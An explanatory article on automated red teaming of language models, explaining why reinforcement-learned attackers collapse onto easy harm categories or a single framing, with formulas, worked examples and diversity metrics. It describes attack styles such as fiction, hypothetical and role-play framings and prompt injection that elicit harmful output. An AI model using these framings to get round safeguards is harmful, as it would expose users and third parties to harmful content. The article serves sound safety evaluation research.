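# Attacker collapse onto easy harm categories in automated red teaming

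## Automated red teaming and harm categories

Automated red teaming uses one program to search for inputs that make a language model produce harmful output. People first did this work by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes red teaming as searching for a model's harmful outputs, manually or automatically, and then changing the model so that it stops producing them. For that study, 324 crowdworkers wrote 38,961 attacks for the AI company Anthropic. Automated methods replace the crowdworkers with software, usually a second language model, which can write thousands of attacks. What the second model targets depends on how its builders reward it.

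Category collapse is the concentration of an attacker's attempts or successes on a few kinds of harm. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Active Attacks*, where they trained several attacking models against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The untuned model blocked only about 9% of prompts from one attacker, which was trained with a method that aims at variety. But Yun and colleagues describe this attacker as having converged on a single category out of the eleven their classifier could recognise, so its high success rate is next to no evidence about the other ten. The six sample prompts they print for it all fall under privacy, and all are variations on finding out where somebody lives or is. Six samples are not a full count, and the block rate varied a good deal over three training runs.

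### Attacker, target and judge

In automated red teaming, one program, the attacker, writes a prompt. The target (the model under test) answers it, and the judge, a classifier or another language model, classifies the answer as harmful or not. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes this process with a language model as the attacker. When the attacker also learns from the results, it receives the judge's score as a reward.

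In an example with invented scores, the attacker writes a one-line question about locating a stranger's home, and the target lists some methods. The judge reads the question and answer and returns a 0.92 probability that the exchange is unsafe, along with a code for the privacy category. A training algorithm uses the 0.92 as the reward and adjusts the attacker's parameters to make this question and similar ones more likely on the next attempt. If the target had refused, the judge might have returned 0.03, and the algorithm would not have made such questions more likely, and might have made them less likely. Training consists of many thousands of these attempts.

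In the basic loop, the reward is only the probability of harm, so the category code does not affect the update. A score of 0.92 earns the attacker the same reward whether the category is privacy or hate, and whether it is the first success in that category or the five-hundredth.

The judge also determines what counts as harm, and judges differ. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) compares eight judges on identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from a Llama 3 model, the success rate was 1.9% according to one judge, 7.7% according to another, and 5.0% according to a human annotator. The judge with the highest figure, OpenAI's moderation classifier, has no category for misinformation. Across the two models in the comparison, it missed 35 successes that the annotator marked, 23 of which were answers to misinformation requests. An attacker trained against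 such a judge would get little reward for eliciting misinformation, even if the target produced it readily, and would shift to other categories.

### How the attacker learns

Most of the attackers in this literature learn by reinforcement learning. The attacker produces an output, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards outputs that scored well. Its policy is its current way of choosing outputs, which for a language model is the probability it gives to each possible text. The attacker learns only from the rewards for its own attempts, without being shown a correct attack.

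At the extreme, this process can train the attacker to write a single prompt forever, because repeating a prompt that works nearly every time earns the highest expected reward. It can also reward nonsense strings that fool the judge. Developers usually limit both problems with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another and is zero when the two are identical. They keep a frozen copy of the attacker from before training and subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting away from that copy. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, the policy (here, the attacker) can still seek reward, but it is penalized for making outputs likely that were unlikely under the frozen model.

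Suppose the frozen model would write a certain prompt once in 1,000 attempts, and the trained attacker writes it once in ten. The penalty for that prompt is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, times a weight that the developers choose. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, almost half of the maximum reward of 1. With a weight of 0.01, it is under 0.05, which is small compared with the reward for a successful attack.

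Perez and colleagues added this penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-scoring output, and they tried several weights. They tested a 280-billion-parameter chatbot for offensive language. Questions from an untrained attacker drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. At the lowest weight they tried, questions from the trained attacker did so over 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept asking one hypothetical that worked. The penalty therefore limits narrowing to a degree that depends on its weight, though it does not rule it out. It keeps prompts readable and close to what the starting model would have written, but has no term for the spread of harms among them.

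### Harm categories and attack styles

A tester needs a list of harm categories to tell whether an attacker has collapsed onto one of them. A common choice is the list built into Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that sorts unsafe responses into 14 categories. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the definitions, which are shortened here.

| Category | What the response contains or assists |
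|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Violence against people or animals, terrorism included |
| Non-violent crimes | Fraud, theft, drug and weapons offences, labour trafficking, hacking |
| Sex-related crimes | Sex trafficking, assault, harassment, prostitution |
| Child sexual exploitation | Sexual abuse of children |
| Defamation | Provably false statements that damage a living person's name |
| Specialized advice | Financial, medical or legal advice; false assurances of safety |
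| Privacy | Nonpublic personal information that puts someone's security at risk |
| Intellectual property | Possible infringement of a third party's rights |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or large explosive weapons |
| Hate | Content that dehumanises people for traits such as race, faith or disability |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide, self-injury, disordered eating |
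| Sexual content | Erotica |
| Elections | False information about how, when or where to vote |
| Code interpreter abuse | Misuse of a tool that runs code |

The classes vary widely in breadth. "Non-violent crimes" covers everything from money laundering to vandalism, while "elections" covers little more than the mechanics of voting. An attacker could ask only about computer intrusion in the "non-violent crimes" class, and the tally would still record a success there.

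Other lists divide harms differently. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, sorts 510 harmful behaviours into seven subject categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. It also sorts them by form into 200 plain text requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material, 100 requests with a passage of context and 110 with an image. Cybercrime has its own category in HarmBench, whereas Llama Guard 3 puts most of it under non-violent crimes. Misinformation also has its own category there, but in Llama Guard 3 only falsehoods about elections or living people have an obvious place. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses 12 categories in three groups. The number of categories an attacker reached therefore means little unless the reader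 knows which list was used.

Wang and colleagues list 11 attack styles, or ways of making a request, alongside the 14 harm categories. Most of the styles come from an earlier system, Rainbow Teaming. They include role play, slang, deliberate misspelling, appeals to authority, hypotheticals and plain requests with no disguise. Any style can be combined with any category, which makes a grid of 154 cells. Llama Guard 3 assigns the category from the prompt and the target's response. No ready-made classifier for style existed, so Wang and colleagues instructed general-purpose language models to label it.

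### Attack success rate

The main metric in most red teaming is the attack success rate, which can be measured per attempt or per goal. Suppose a tester sets four goals, each in a different category, and the attacker makes ten attempts at each. It succeeds nine times on the first goal, once each on the second and third, and never on the fourth. The rate per attempt is 11 out of 40, or 27.5%. The rate per goal, which counts a goal as met if any attempt succeeds, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Neither rate shows that nine of the eleven successes belong to one category.

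Both versions are in use. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate for a given behaviour as the share of test cases that elicit it, which is a rate per attempt. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a report on OpenAI's automated attacker, counts the share of test instances on which at least one attack works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how much the two rates can differ. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works once in a hundred tries therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, the number behind one published result that they examined. They also put 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using more random sampling but no attack technique, and reached a per-goal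 rate of 83%.

Harm categories are hard to compare when the success rate counts whether any of many attempts succeeds. After 392 attempts, a category where the target fails 1% of the time and one where it fails half the time both show a rate close to 100%.

### What the results are for

Developers want successful attacks so they can train the target against them and estimate how safe it is. Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's attacker mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material, such as a web page, that hijack a model reading it. They then used the attacker to generate training data for GPT-5.6 and to measure that model's robustness.

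Training needs a broad range of attacks because a target model learns to refuse the ones it was trained on. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen model to refuse prompts from the collapsed attacker in the opening example. The model then blocked 99.8% of that attacker's prompts, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that it was safe. When tested against a second attacker, whose samples covered six categories, it blocked 69% on average, and the rate varied widely between runs.

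Estimation needs breadth for a different reason. Chouldechova and colleagues separate red teaming as an existence proof from red teaming as measurement. One harmful answer proves that the target can fail, however the attacker found it. But a failure rate is meaningful only for a stated distribution of goals, and an attacker that drifts towards privacy goals during training changes that distribution. Finding no failures is just as hard to interpret. Perez and colleagues note that it is evidence of low risk only on the kinds of cases tested, and a collapsed attacker has hardly tested most kinds. Yet of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 gave an attack success rate and only 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks.

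### Who chooses the goal

The instructions for the collapsed attacker in the opening example didn't name a harm, so it could settle on whichever harms earned reward easily. Other systems give the attacker a goal on every attempt. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first generate a varied set of goals, then have a separately trained attacker write prompts for them. Wang and colleagues draw a category and a style from their grid each time and tell the attacker to produce that combination. Wallace and colleagues give their attacker an objective for each scenario, such as extracting simulated private data.

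The tester decides how many attempts a goal-conditioned attacker makes in each category, so an attacker that follows its instructions cannot drop a category because it is hard. Its successes may still be concentrated in the easy categories, but its failures in the others are recorded.

Assigning goals to an attacker does not rule out style collapse, where its attacks concentrate on a few framings or wordings. The "invisible" questions were an early case. Beutel and colleagues found that even with varied goals, their attacker often learned a fairly small set of tactics, so they added another reward to counter this. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a milder effect in an attacker that works towards many different goals. Reinforcement learning made the attacker more successful, but its successful attacks were on average slightly less diverse than those of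 the untrained model.

Category collapse can also occur when the wording of prompts varies. Yun and colleagues measured how far apart prompts lay in a sentence-embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together. Prompts from two of the older methods were fairly far apart but covered few categories. Prompts from the study's simplest attacker were close together and also covered few categories. Its six sample prompts use only two wordings of a single question about network intrusion.

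*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) provides the cleanest demonstration of style collapse by itself because it held the goals fixed. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours, before training and at intervals during it, and its reward depended only on success. By the end of training, in each of three runs, the average distance between attacks on the same behaviour had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value, while success on the first try had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Every behaviour received the same number of attempts, so a count of attempts by harm would have been even.

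## Why an attacker rewarded for success concentrates on the easiest category

An attacker can drift towards easy harms only if some harms are easier to elicit than others, and the measured differences are large. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attack uses before it has succeeded on half of its test behaviours. For Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small open model with additional safety training, that amount varied about fivefold between harm categories, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment and bullying the most. The attack wrapped each request in a randomly chosen template and switched to another if it failed, up to ten times, so the categories that needed more computation mostly needed more tries.

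Safety training seems to have caused part of the unevenness. Overall, this attack needed slightly more computation against the safety-trained model than against the original, but in cybercrime and illegal activities it gained more per unit of computation against the safety-trained model. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect the training data is responsible, because other researchers have found that safety datasets cover some harms more than three times as heavily as others, but they didn't test that explanation. They also list category bias in the judge as a limitation. A judge that too often labels answers in one category harmful would make that category look easier to attack than it is.

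*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents, which are language models running inside software that lets them use tools. One of these software packages, built with security in mind, had overall attack success rates of 48.7% for planting an attack and 44.0% for triggering it later. In certain risk categories, its rates were far higher and exceeded those of two packages that were vulnerable across all categories. Which categories are easy also depends on the target. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from an early training run against other models, the attacks did not always transfer well, so a category that is easy on one model may not be easy on another.

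### The best policy under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which Yun and colleagues state for red teaming. Let r(x) be the average reward for prompt x, p_ref(x) the probability that the frozen starting model writes x, and β the weight of the penalty. The attacker that maximises its average reward minus β times the KL divergence writes prompts with probability

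p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of a single prompt, adding a multiplier that holds the total probability at one, and set the result to zero. That leaves log p(x) = log p_ref(x) + r(x)/β + a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes, and β corresponds to the temperature.

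Because of the exponential, modest differences in reward can become large differences in probability. If the starting model writes two prompts equally often, their probabilities end up in the ratio exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. A gap of 0.4 gives a ratio of about 2 when β is 0.5, and about 55 when β is 0.1.

Suppose the starting model writes prompts in three categories equally often, and every prompt within a category earns the same average reward. The formula then gives these shares:

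| Category | Average reward | Share before training | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 33% | 57% | 98% |
| Medium | 0.2 | 33% | 25% | 2% |
| Hard | 0.02 | 33% | 18% | 0.3% |

At β = 0.1, the hard category receives about 30 of every 10,000 attempts. If 2% of attempts in that category succeed, it is more likely than not that none of the 30 will. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every option some probability, provided the starting model does, and describes this as avoiding mode collapse. The proof is correct because an exponential is never zero, but its conclusion still holds when the hard category receives only 0.3% of attempts.

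Starting with a model that favours the hard category makes little difference. If the model had initially made half its attempts in that category and a quarter in each of the other two, the hard category's share at β = 0.1 would be 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

The assumption that all prompts in a category are equally good matters much more. Suppose instead that each prompt either always works or never does, and that 60%, 20% and 2% of the starting model's prompts work in the three categories. The average rewards are the same as before, but the shares at β = 0.1 become 73%, 24% and 2%, because the attacker drops the prompts that fail and keeps the working ones in their original proportions. A smaller β would hardly change the split. Under this assumption, the theory predicts an attacker that favors the easiest category but still produces prompts in all three.

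*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real training tends to miss this milder outcome. With a reward of either 0 or 1 and a very small β, the ideal policy is the starting model restricted to its successful outputs. The argument assumes that the trained model can't match that distribution exactly under any parameter setting. Training then moves towards whichever policy succeeds most often among those the model can represent, even if it is far from the ideal distribution. That policy could be one that repeats a few reliable outputs. The prediction is qualitative and gives no rate of collapse.

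KL divergence is not symmetric, and penalising it in the other direction reduces the concentration on one category. This reversed penalty is large when the model gives little probability to text its starting model often writes. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses it for models that learn to solve problems by several strategies. The combined share of the weaker strategies is then at most proportional to β divided by the reward gap, so it can shrink much more slowly than under the exponential formula. In the three-category example, with equal rewards inside each category and β = 0.1, the split would be about 87%, 8% and 5%. The best strategy still dominates once the gap is large enough relative to β.

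Developers could also raise β, but this can greatly reduce success. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measured the trade-off outside red teaming, on a small Qwen model. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the model kept its variety on a task called PantryPlan and solved 82.5% of problems within eight tries. On another task, MathIR, it solved only 20.7% with the same weight, whereas a method that replayed earlier solutions reached 81.6%. A strong penalty helps only if the starting model is varied and competent. Untrained attackers often aren't competent. In Tava's experiments, about 4% of their attacks succeeded.

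### How a small lead grows

The formula describes the end of training, if training gets that far. Before then, the attacker learns from attempts it chose itself, so an early lead in one category affects what it learns next. As a crude simplification, suppose each round's attempts are divided among the categories in proportion to the previous round's successes. If three categories start with equal shares and have success rates of 60%, 20% and 2%, their shares after one round are 73%, 24% and 2%. After two rounds they are 90%, 10% and 0.1%, and after three the hardest category gets less than one attempt in 10,000.

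Much smaller advantages also compound. If two categories have success rates of 60% and 50%, the ratio of attempts between them grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, reaching about 6 to 1 after ten rounds and 38 to 1 after twenty.

Gradient-based training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but it has similar feedback. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses an idealised learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. An outcome's advantage, a, is the amount by which its reward exceeds the learner's current average. If p is the outcome's current probability, training pushes the outcome up in proportion to p × a. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes i and j then changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j. A more probable outcome therefore gets a larger push than a less probable one with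 the same advantage.

Rewarding success can favour a category that isn't the easiest. Suppose half of an attacker's prompts concern privacy and succeed 50% of the time, a tenth concern hate and succeed 60% of the time, and the rest never succeed. The average reward is 0.31. The push towards privacy is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.31), or 0.095, and the push towards hate is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.31), or 0.029. Privacy's lead grows even though hate is easier, because the attacker was already writing more privacy prompts.

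Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling collapse inevitable under this kind of objective, whatever the regularisation. A KL penalty changes the objective, and the optimum then keeps some probability on everything. They also say that the argument doesn't depend on unequal rewards, but if all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and their equation predicts no change. Any lead then has to come from sampling noise or from the presence of some worse option. Even in the privacy example, exact training would eventually shift from privacy to hate, because once privacy fills most attempts, the average reward approaches 0.5 and only hate beats it. A real attacker works from limited samples, however, and by then hate prompts may be too rare to appear in them.

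In their experiments on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard algorithm collapsed, putting most of its probability on one region even when it received a bonus for randomness.

### When the tester assigns the goals

A goal-conditioned attacker can drift to easier harms unless its reward depends on keeping to its goal. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with AdvGRPO, a training method in which a judge rates how faithful each prompt is to its assigned objective. The method multiplies that rating by the combined ratings for strategy and fluency, so a fluent prompt about an easier objective scores close to zero on this part of the reward.

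The attacker may still learn very little from the hard categories. Many recent attackers, including AdvGRPO, learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker makes a group of attempts at one goal, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing about that goal in that round.

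The chance that every attempt in a group fails depends steeply on the category's difficulty. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, all 16 attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − s)^16, which is 72% for a category with a 2% success rate and 3% for one with a 20% rate. With eight attempts per group, the figure for the 2% category rises to 85%. These numbers apply to a reward that is either 0 or 1. Bullwinkel and colleagues used graded scores, so failed attempts in the same group could still receive different scores.

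Dividing by the standard deviation partly makes up for this by giving rare successes extra weight. A single success among 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.9, compared with about 0.8 for each success when there are ten. But this doesn't fully compensate for the groups in which nothing succeeds. The total upward push in a category is the sum of the successes' advantages in each group, averaged over all groups. The push at a 20% success rate is about eight times the push at 2% without the division, and about five times with it.

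Tava's first set of training runs used groups of 16 and rewarded the attacker only for success. Over the first three updates, about 4% of attacks succeeded, and only 39% of groups gave the attacker anything to learn from. At that success rate, about half would have done so if all goals had been equally hard, which suggests that the successes were concentrated on the easier goals. By the last three updates, the success rate was about 40% and 89% of groups were useful.

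The attacker uses the same parameters for every goal, so the goals that succeed early have the most influence on the style it uses for the rest. In Tava's runs, this seems to have helped with the hard goals. On each of the 26 behaviours used to monitor progress, at least one attack in eight succeeded by the end. It is still unclear how well the learned style would work on harms it doesn't suit.

### Early evidence of narrowing

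Perez and colleagues first observed this when their attacker kept returning to a question about being invisible. Their reward may be part of the explanation. They used −log(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability of offence, rather than p itself. This reward is 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, so one nearly certain success earned more reward than several doubtful ones combined.

The attacker's questions narrowed somewhat even before reinforcement learning. When Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had already drawn offensive replies, it succeeded about as often as an attacker that was only given such questions as examples, but its questions were less diverse. With reinforcement learning at the strongest of the three KL penalties they tried, the questions were about as difficult and diverse as those written by paid human adversaries.

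AdvGRPO's attacker narrowed similarly, with a newer algorithm and a stronger target. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 200 steps, then had it write eight attacks for each test objective. In the samples they inspected, the attacker almost always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel and varied only the phrasing.

The researchers tried two remedies, both of which act on the attacker's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). One adds a bonus whenever entropy falls below a set level in the first five tokens, where the attacker commits to an approach. The average distance between attacks on the same objective rose from 0.30 to 0.34, while the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker now mentioned documentaries, screenplays and training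 courses as well as novels, but it still placed the request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. Raising the maximum strength of the bonus from 0.1 to 0.15 made the output incoherent.

The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, needs no bonus and instead rescales the training signal so that tokens that raise entropy balance those that lower it. Entropy stayed stable and success held at 83.8%, but the distance between attacks was still 0.30 and the fiction framing still dominated. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that collapse happens at the level of strategy. An attacker can vary its wording while following the same strategy, and the reward does not encourage it to try a different one.

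This comparison doesn't include the untrained attacker's diversity, so it shows how the remedies compare but not how much variety training removed. Each figure also appears to come from a single trained attacker.

### Where the narrowing starts

Tava's two studies tracked diversity through training with a measure called attack diversity retention, which gave the figures of 61% to 63% in the previous section. The measure takes the average embedding distance between attacks on each behaviour, adds these averages up over all behaviours, and divides the total by the same sum for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training.

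The first study also labelled the framing of each successful attack. Across the three runs, hypothetical framing rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while requests to put the content into another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. The runs lost nearly the same amount of diversity but ended with different mixes of framings. At the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another, where three other framings each had a substantial share. Counting framings would have missed much of the narrowing in that second run. Attacks also grew longer, and longer attacks tend to lie closer together in the embedding. Among attacks of similar length, diversity retention was 68% to 72%, so length accounts for part of the loss.

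*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) examines six possible causes to find where the loss of diversity begins. The evidence comes from three new runs and the saved records of the three earlier ones.

| Candidate cause | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The target learns to refuse, leaving fewer attacks that work | Narrowing came sooner against a frozen target | Not required |
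| Some attacks succeed more often than others | Attacks resembling earlier successes did better in every run | Present, source unknown |
| The reward reinforces whatever succeeded | Successes were less varied than all attacks in 72 of 72 updates of the earlier runs | Consistent with the records, not tested directly |
| The cap on training examples distorts the sample | The selected examples matched the full set | Ruled out |
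| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | A run with only small updates still narrowed | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The measure reflects length or wording | Adjusting for length raised retention by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part |

The three new runs shared a random seed and lasted 24 iterations, with one attacker update per iteration. In one run, the target received further safety training after every second iteration. In another, it stayed frozen. The third run retrained the target and halved the attacker's learning rate. In all three, Tava measured success on fresh attacks against the original target, without the further safety training.

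| Measure | Target retrained | Target frozen | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeed, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeed, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Winner-neighbour advantage, iterations 2–12 | 13.3 points | 13.5 points | 13.8 points |

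In this set-up, retraining the target delayed the attacker's loss of variety but did not prevent it. Retraining looked effective at iteration 12, but almost all of the difference had gone by iteration 24. Each retraining was light, at about 12 optimisation steps, and heavier retraining might do more. The slower attacker kept more of its variety, but at iteration 12 it was also far less successful than the others, so some of its apparent advantage at that point reflects less progress.

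Tava matched each new attack to the most similar attack on the same behaviour from the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed in iterations 2 to 12, and 10 to 14 points more likely in later iterations. This winner-neighbour advantage was about the same just after the target was retrained as between retrainings. An attacker therefore benefits from copying its successes throughout training.

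The attacker also abandons approaches that still work. Late in the run with the retrained target, one four-word opening began 83% to 88% of all training attacks. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for all other attacks. A ten-point advantage in success accompanied a much larger difference in frequency, as one would expect if small advantages compound.

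The evidence has serious limits. Each arm was run only once, and the arms with the retrained and frozen targets already differed in diversity retention after the second iteration (0.915 and 1.074), even though their settings had been identical until then. All results after iteration 12 are exploratory, because Tava decided to continue after seeing the earlier ones. A single classifier judged every attack, without a human audit, so the lasting advantage of some attacks might reflect a weakness in the target or only a bias in the classifier. The explanation that best fits the records is that some attacks keep an advantage and a success-only reward amplifies it, but Tava never tested this directly by changing the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped.

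### From attack styles to harm categories

All of these experiments measure style collapse. Perez and colleagues looked for one kind of harm in the experiment where the attacker collapsed, and Tava assigned the attacker's goals, as did Bullwinkel and colleagues. The attacker that wrote only about people's whereabouts is different because it chose its own harms.

The mechanism should carry over to an attacker that can choose its harm categories. A success-only reward doesn't depend on how attempts are spread across categories or framings, and the KL-penalised formula applies to both in the same way. Tava's frozen arm suggests that collapse can occur even when the target doesn't adapt. If an attacker drops framings that still succeed half the time, it can presumably drop categories in the same way. A category's small share of the attempts is then poor evidence that the target handles it safely.

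The speed and size of the effect don't carry over to categories. The gaps between categories may be wider than the ten-point gap between common and uncommon openings, which would make category collapse faster. But switching harms may take a larger change in the attacker than switching framings. The two entropy remedies look unpromising for categories because they vary the wording, and the choice of harm has even less to do with wording than the choice of framing does. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested them only with assigned goals.

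When an attacker is assigned its goals, style collapse can distort the results by category even though every category gets its full number of attempts. If nearly all attacks use one framing, the success rate in each category measures how well that framing works there. For example, a fictional setting might get the target to give instructions for fraud but help little with a request for a real person's address. The low success rate for privacy would then reflect the attacker's reliance on fictional settings more than the target's resistance to privacy attacks.

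## How to tell whether an attacker has collapsed

A tester should begin by counting attempts and successes in each harm category. If a category has no successes, the attacker may have tried it and failed, or hardly tried it, and success counts alone can't distinguish the two. The table gives invented results for an attacker that chose its own harms and made 1,000 attempts.

| Category | Attempts | Successes | Share of successes |
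|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 480 | 300 | 60% |
| Cybercrime | 240 | 125 | 25% |
| Weapons | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Fraud | 80 | 40 | 8% |
| Hate | 50 | 20 | 4% |
| Self-harm | 25 | 10 | 2% |
| Violence | 20 | 5 | 1% |
| Defamation | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Sexual content | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Elections | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Four categories have no successes, but only weapons had enough attempts for that to be informative. Its hundred failures are some evidence that the target resists this attacker's weapons prompts. Defamation had only four attempts, and if such attacks worked half the time, four independent attempts would still all fail one time in 16. In *ASPIRE*, a system that searches for prompt injections against agents, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) map confirmed vulnerabilities separately from partial, failed and untested ideas, and they don't treat a failed attempt as proof of security.

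Counting attempts requires a category label for failed prompts too. A classifier that names a category only for unsafe exchanges leaves every refused prompt unlabelled. Wang and colleagues avoided this by assigning each prompt to the category to which their classifier gave the highest probability, whatever the prompt's harm score. With a goal-conditioned attacker, the assigned goal can be the wrong label because the prompt may ask for something else. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) have an attacker write prompt injections using a requested technique, then label each successful one by the techniques that appear in its text rather than the one requested.

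### Measuring concentration

The top-two share is the proportion of attempts or successes that fall in the two largest categories. In the example, it is 72% for attempts and 85% for successes. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't show how the rest are distributed among the other categories.

The concentration index uses the whole distribution. It is the sum of the squared category shares, Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of category k. For the successes, that is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.08² + 0.04² + 0.02² + 0.01², or 0.43. The index is 1 when everything falls in one category and 0.1 when ten categories are equally common. Economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. According to *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020), it began as a measure of concentration in industrial production and is now used mainly in competition law.

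Entropy, H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, gives more weight to the small categories. For the successes it is 1.11, which is hard to interpret alone. Its exponential, e^1.11 ≈ 3.0, is the effective number of categories, so the successes are as spread out as if they fell equally into three categories. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) reports that the ecologist Lou Jost, who argued for this conversion, compared a diversity index to the radius of a sphere, which indicates the volume but is not itself the volume. If every category splits into two equal halves, the effective number doubles, as a measure of diversity should, while the entropy rises by only 0.69.

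| Measure | Attempts | Successes | Ten equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two share | 72% | 85% | 20% |
| Concentration index | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Effective number of categories | 4.4 | 3.0 | 10 |

He and colleagues report entropy as a fraction of its maximum, together with 1 minus the concentration index. They use both because entropy is sensitive to rare categories and the index to dominant ones. When Gemini 3.7 Flash ran their attacks, the harmful consequences it achieved scored 0.90 on the first measure and 0.74 on the second. The smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.59 and 0.48, which He and colleagues describe as mode collapse. Dividing 1 by the concentration index gives the equivalent number of equally common consequences, about 3.8 for Flash and 1.9 for Flash-Lite.

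The two attackers varied their injection methods almost equally, with entropy at 0.775 and 0.768 of the maximum, so counting methods alone would not have shown the difference. These figures also don't reflect repetition, because He and colleagues count each combination of consequence, method and environment once, no matter how often it succeeded. An attacker that keeps repeating one success can therefore look more varied than its output is.

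### Coverage and QD-Score

Testers usually report coverage for a grid of harm categories and attack styles. Wang and colleagues keep the highest-scoring prompt found in each cell and define coverage as the share of cells that hold a prompt. Their QD-Score ("quality-diversity") is the sum of the kept prompts' harm scores.

A prompt can fill an empty cell without succeeding, even if it is a refused question with a harm score of 0.02. The attacker in the invented table occupies nine of ten categories but succeeds in six, so its coverage is 90% if every occupied category counts and 60% if only categories with a successful attack count.

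Ranking by coverage alone can place weaker attacks higher, as it would have in tests against the open model Gemma-2-9B. One attacker that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on example attacks occupied 57% of the 154 cells, with a QD-Score of 31.7. A filtered set of attacks improved by an automated rewriting method occupied only 32% of the cells but had a QD-Score of 34.8. The average harm score per occupied cell was therefore about 0.36 for the attacker and 0.71 for the rewritten set.

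QD-Score mixes breadth with strength. Ten cells scoring 0.3 add up to the same total as three cells scoring 1.0, even though none of the ten counts as a success if the judge's cut-off is 0.5. Wang and colleagues also plot an archive profile, which shows how much of the collection scores above each threshold. If the profile is calculated as a share of all cells, its value at the judge's cut-off is the share of cells that contain a successful attack.

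Damianakis and Psounis count a technique as covered only when it has produced a success. This stricter measure can rank attackers differently from the success rate. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, a search that only refined its first ideas succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

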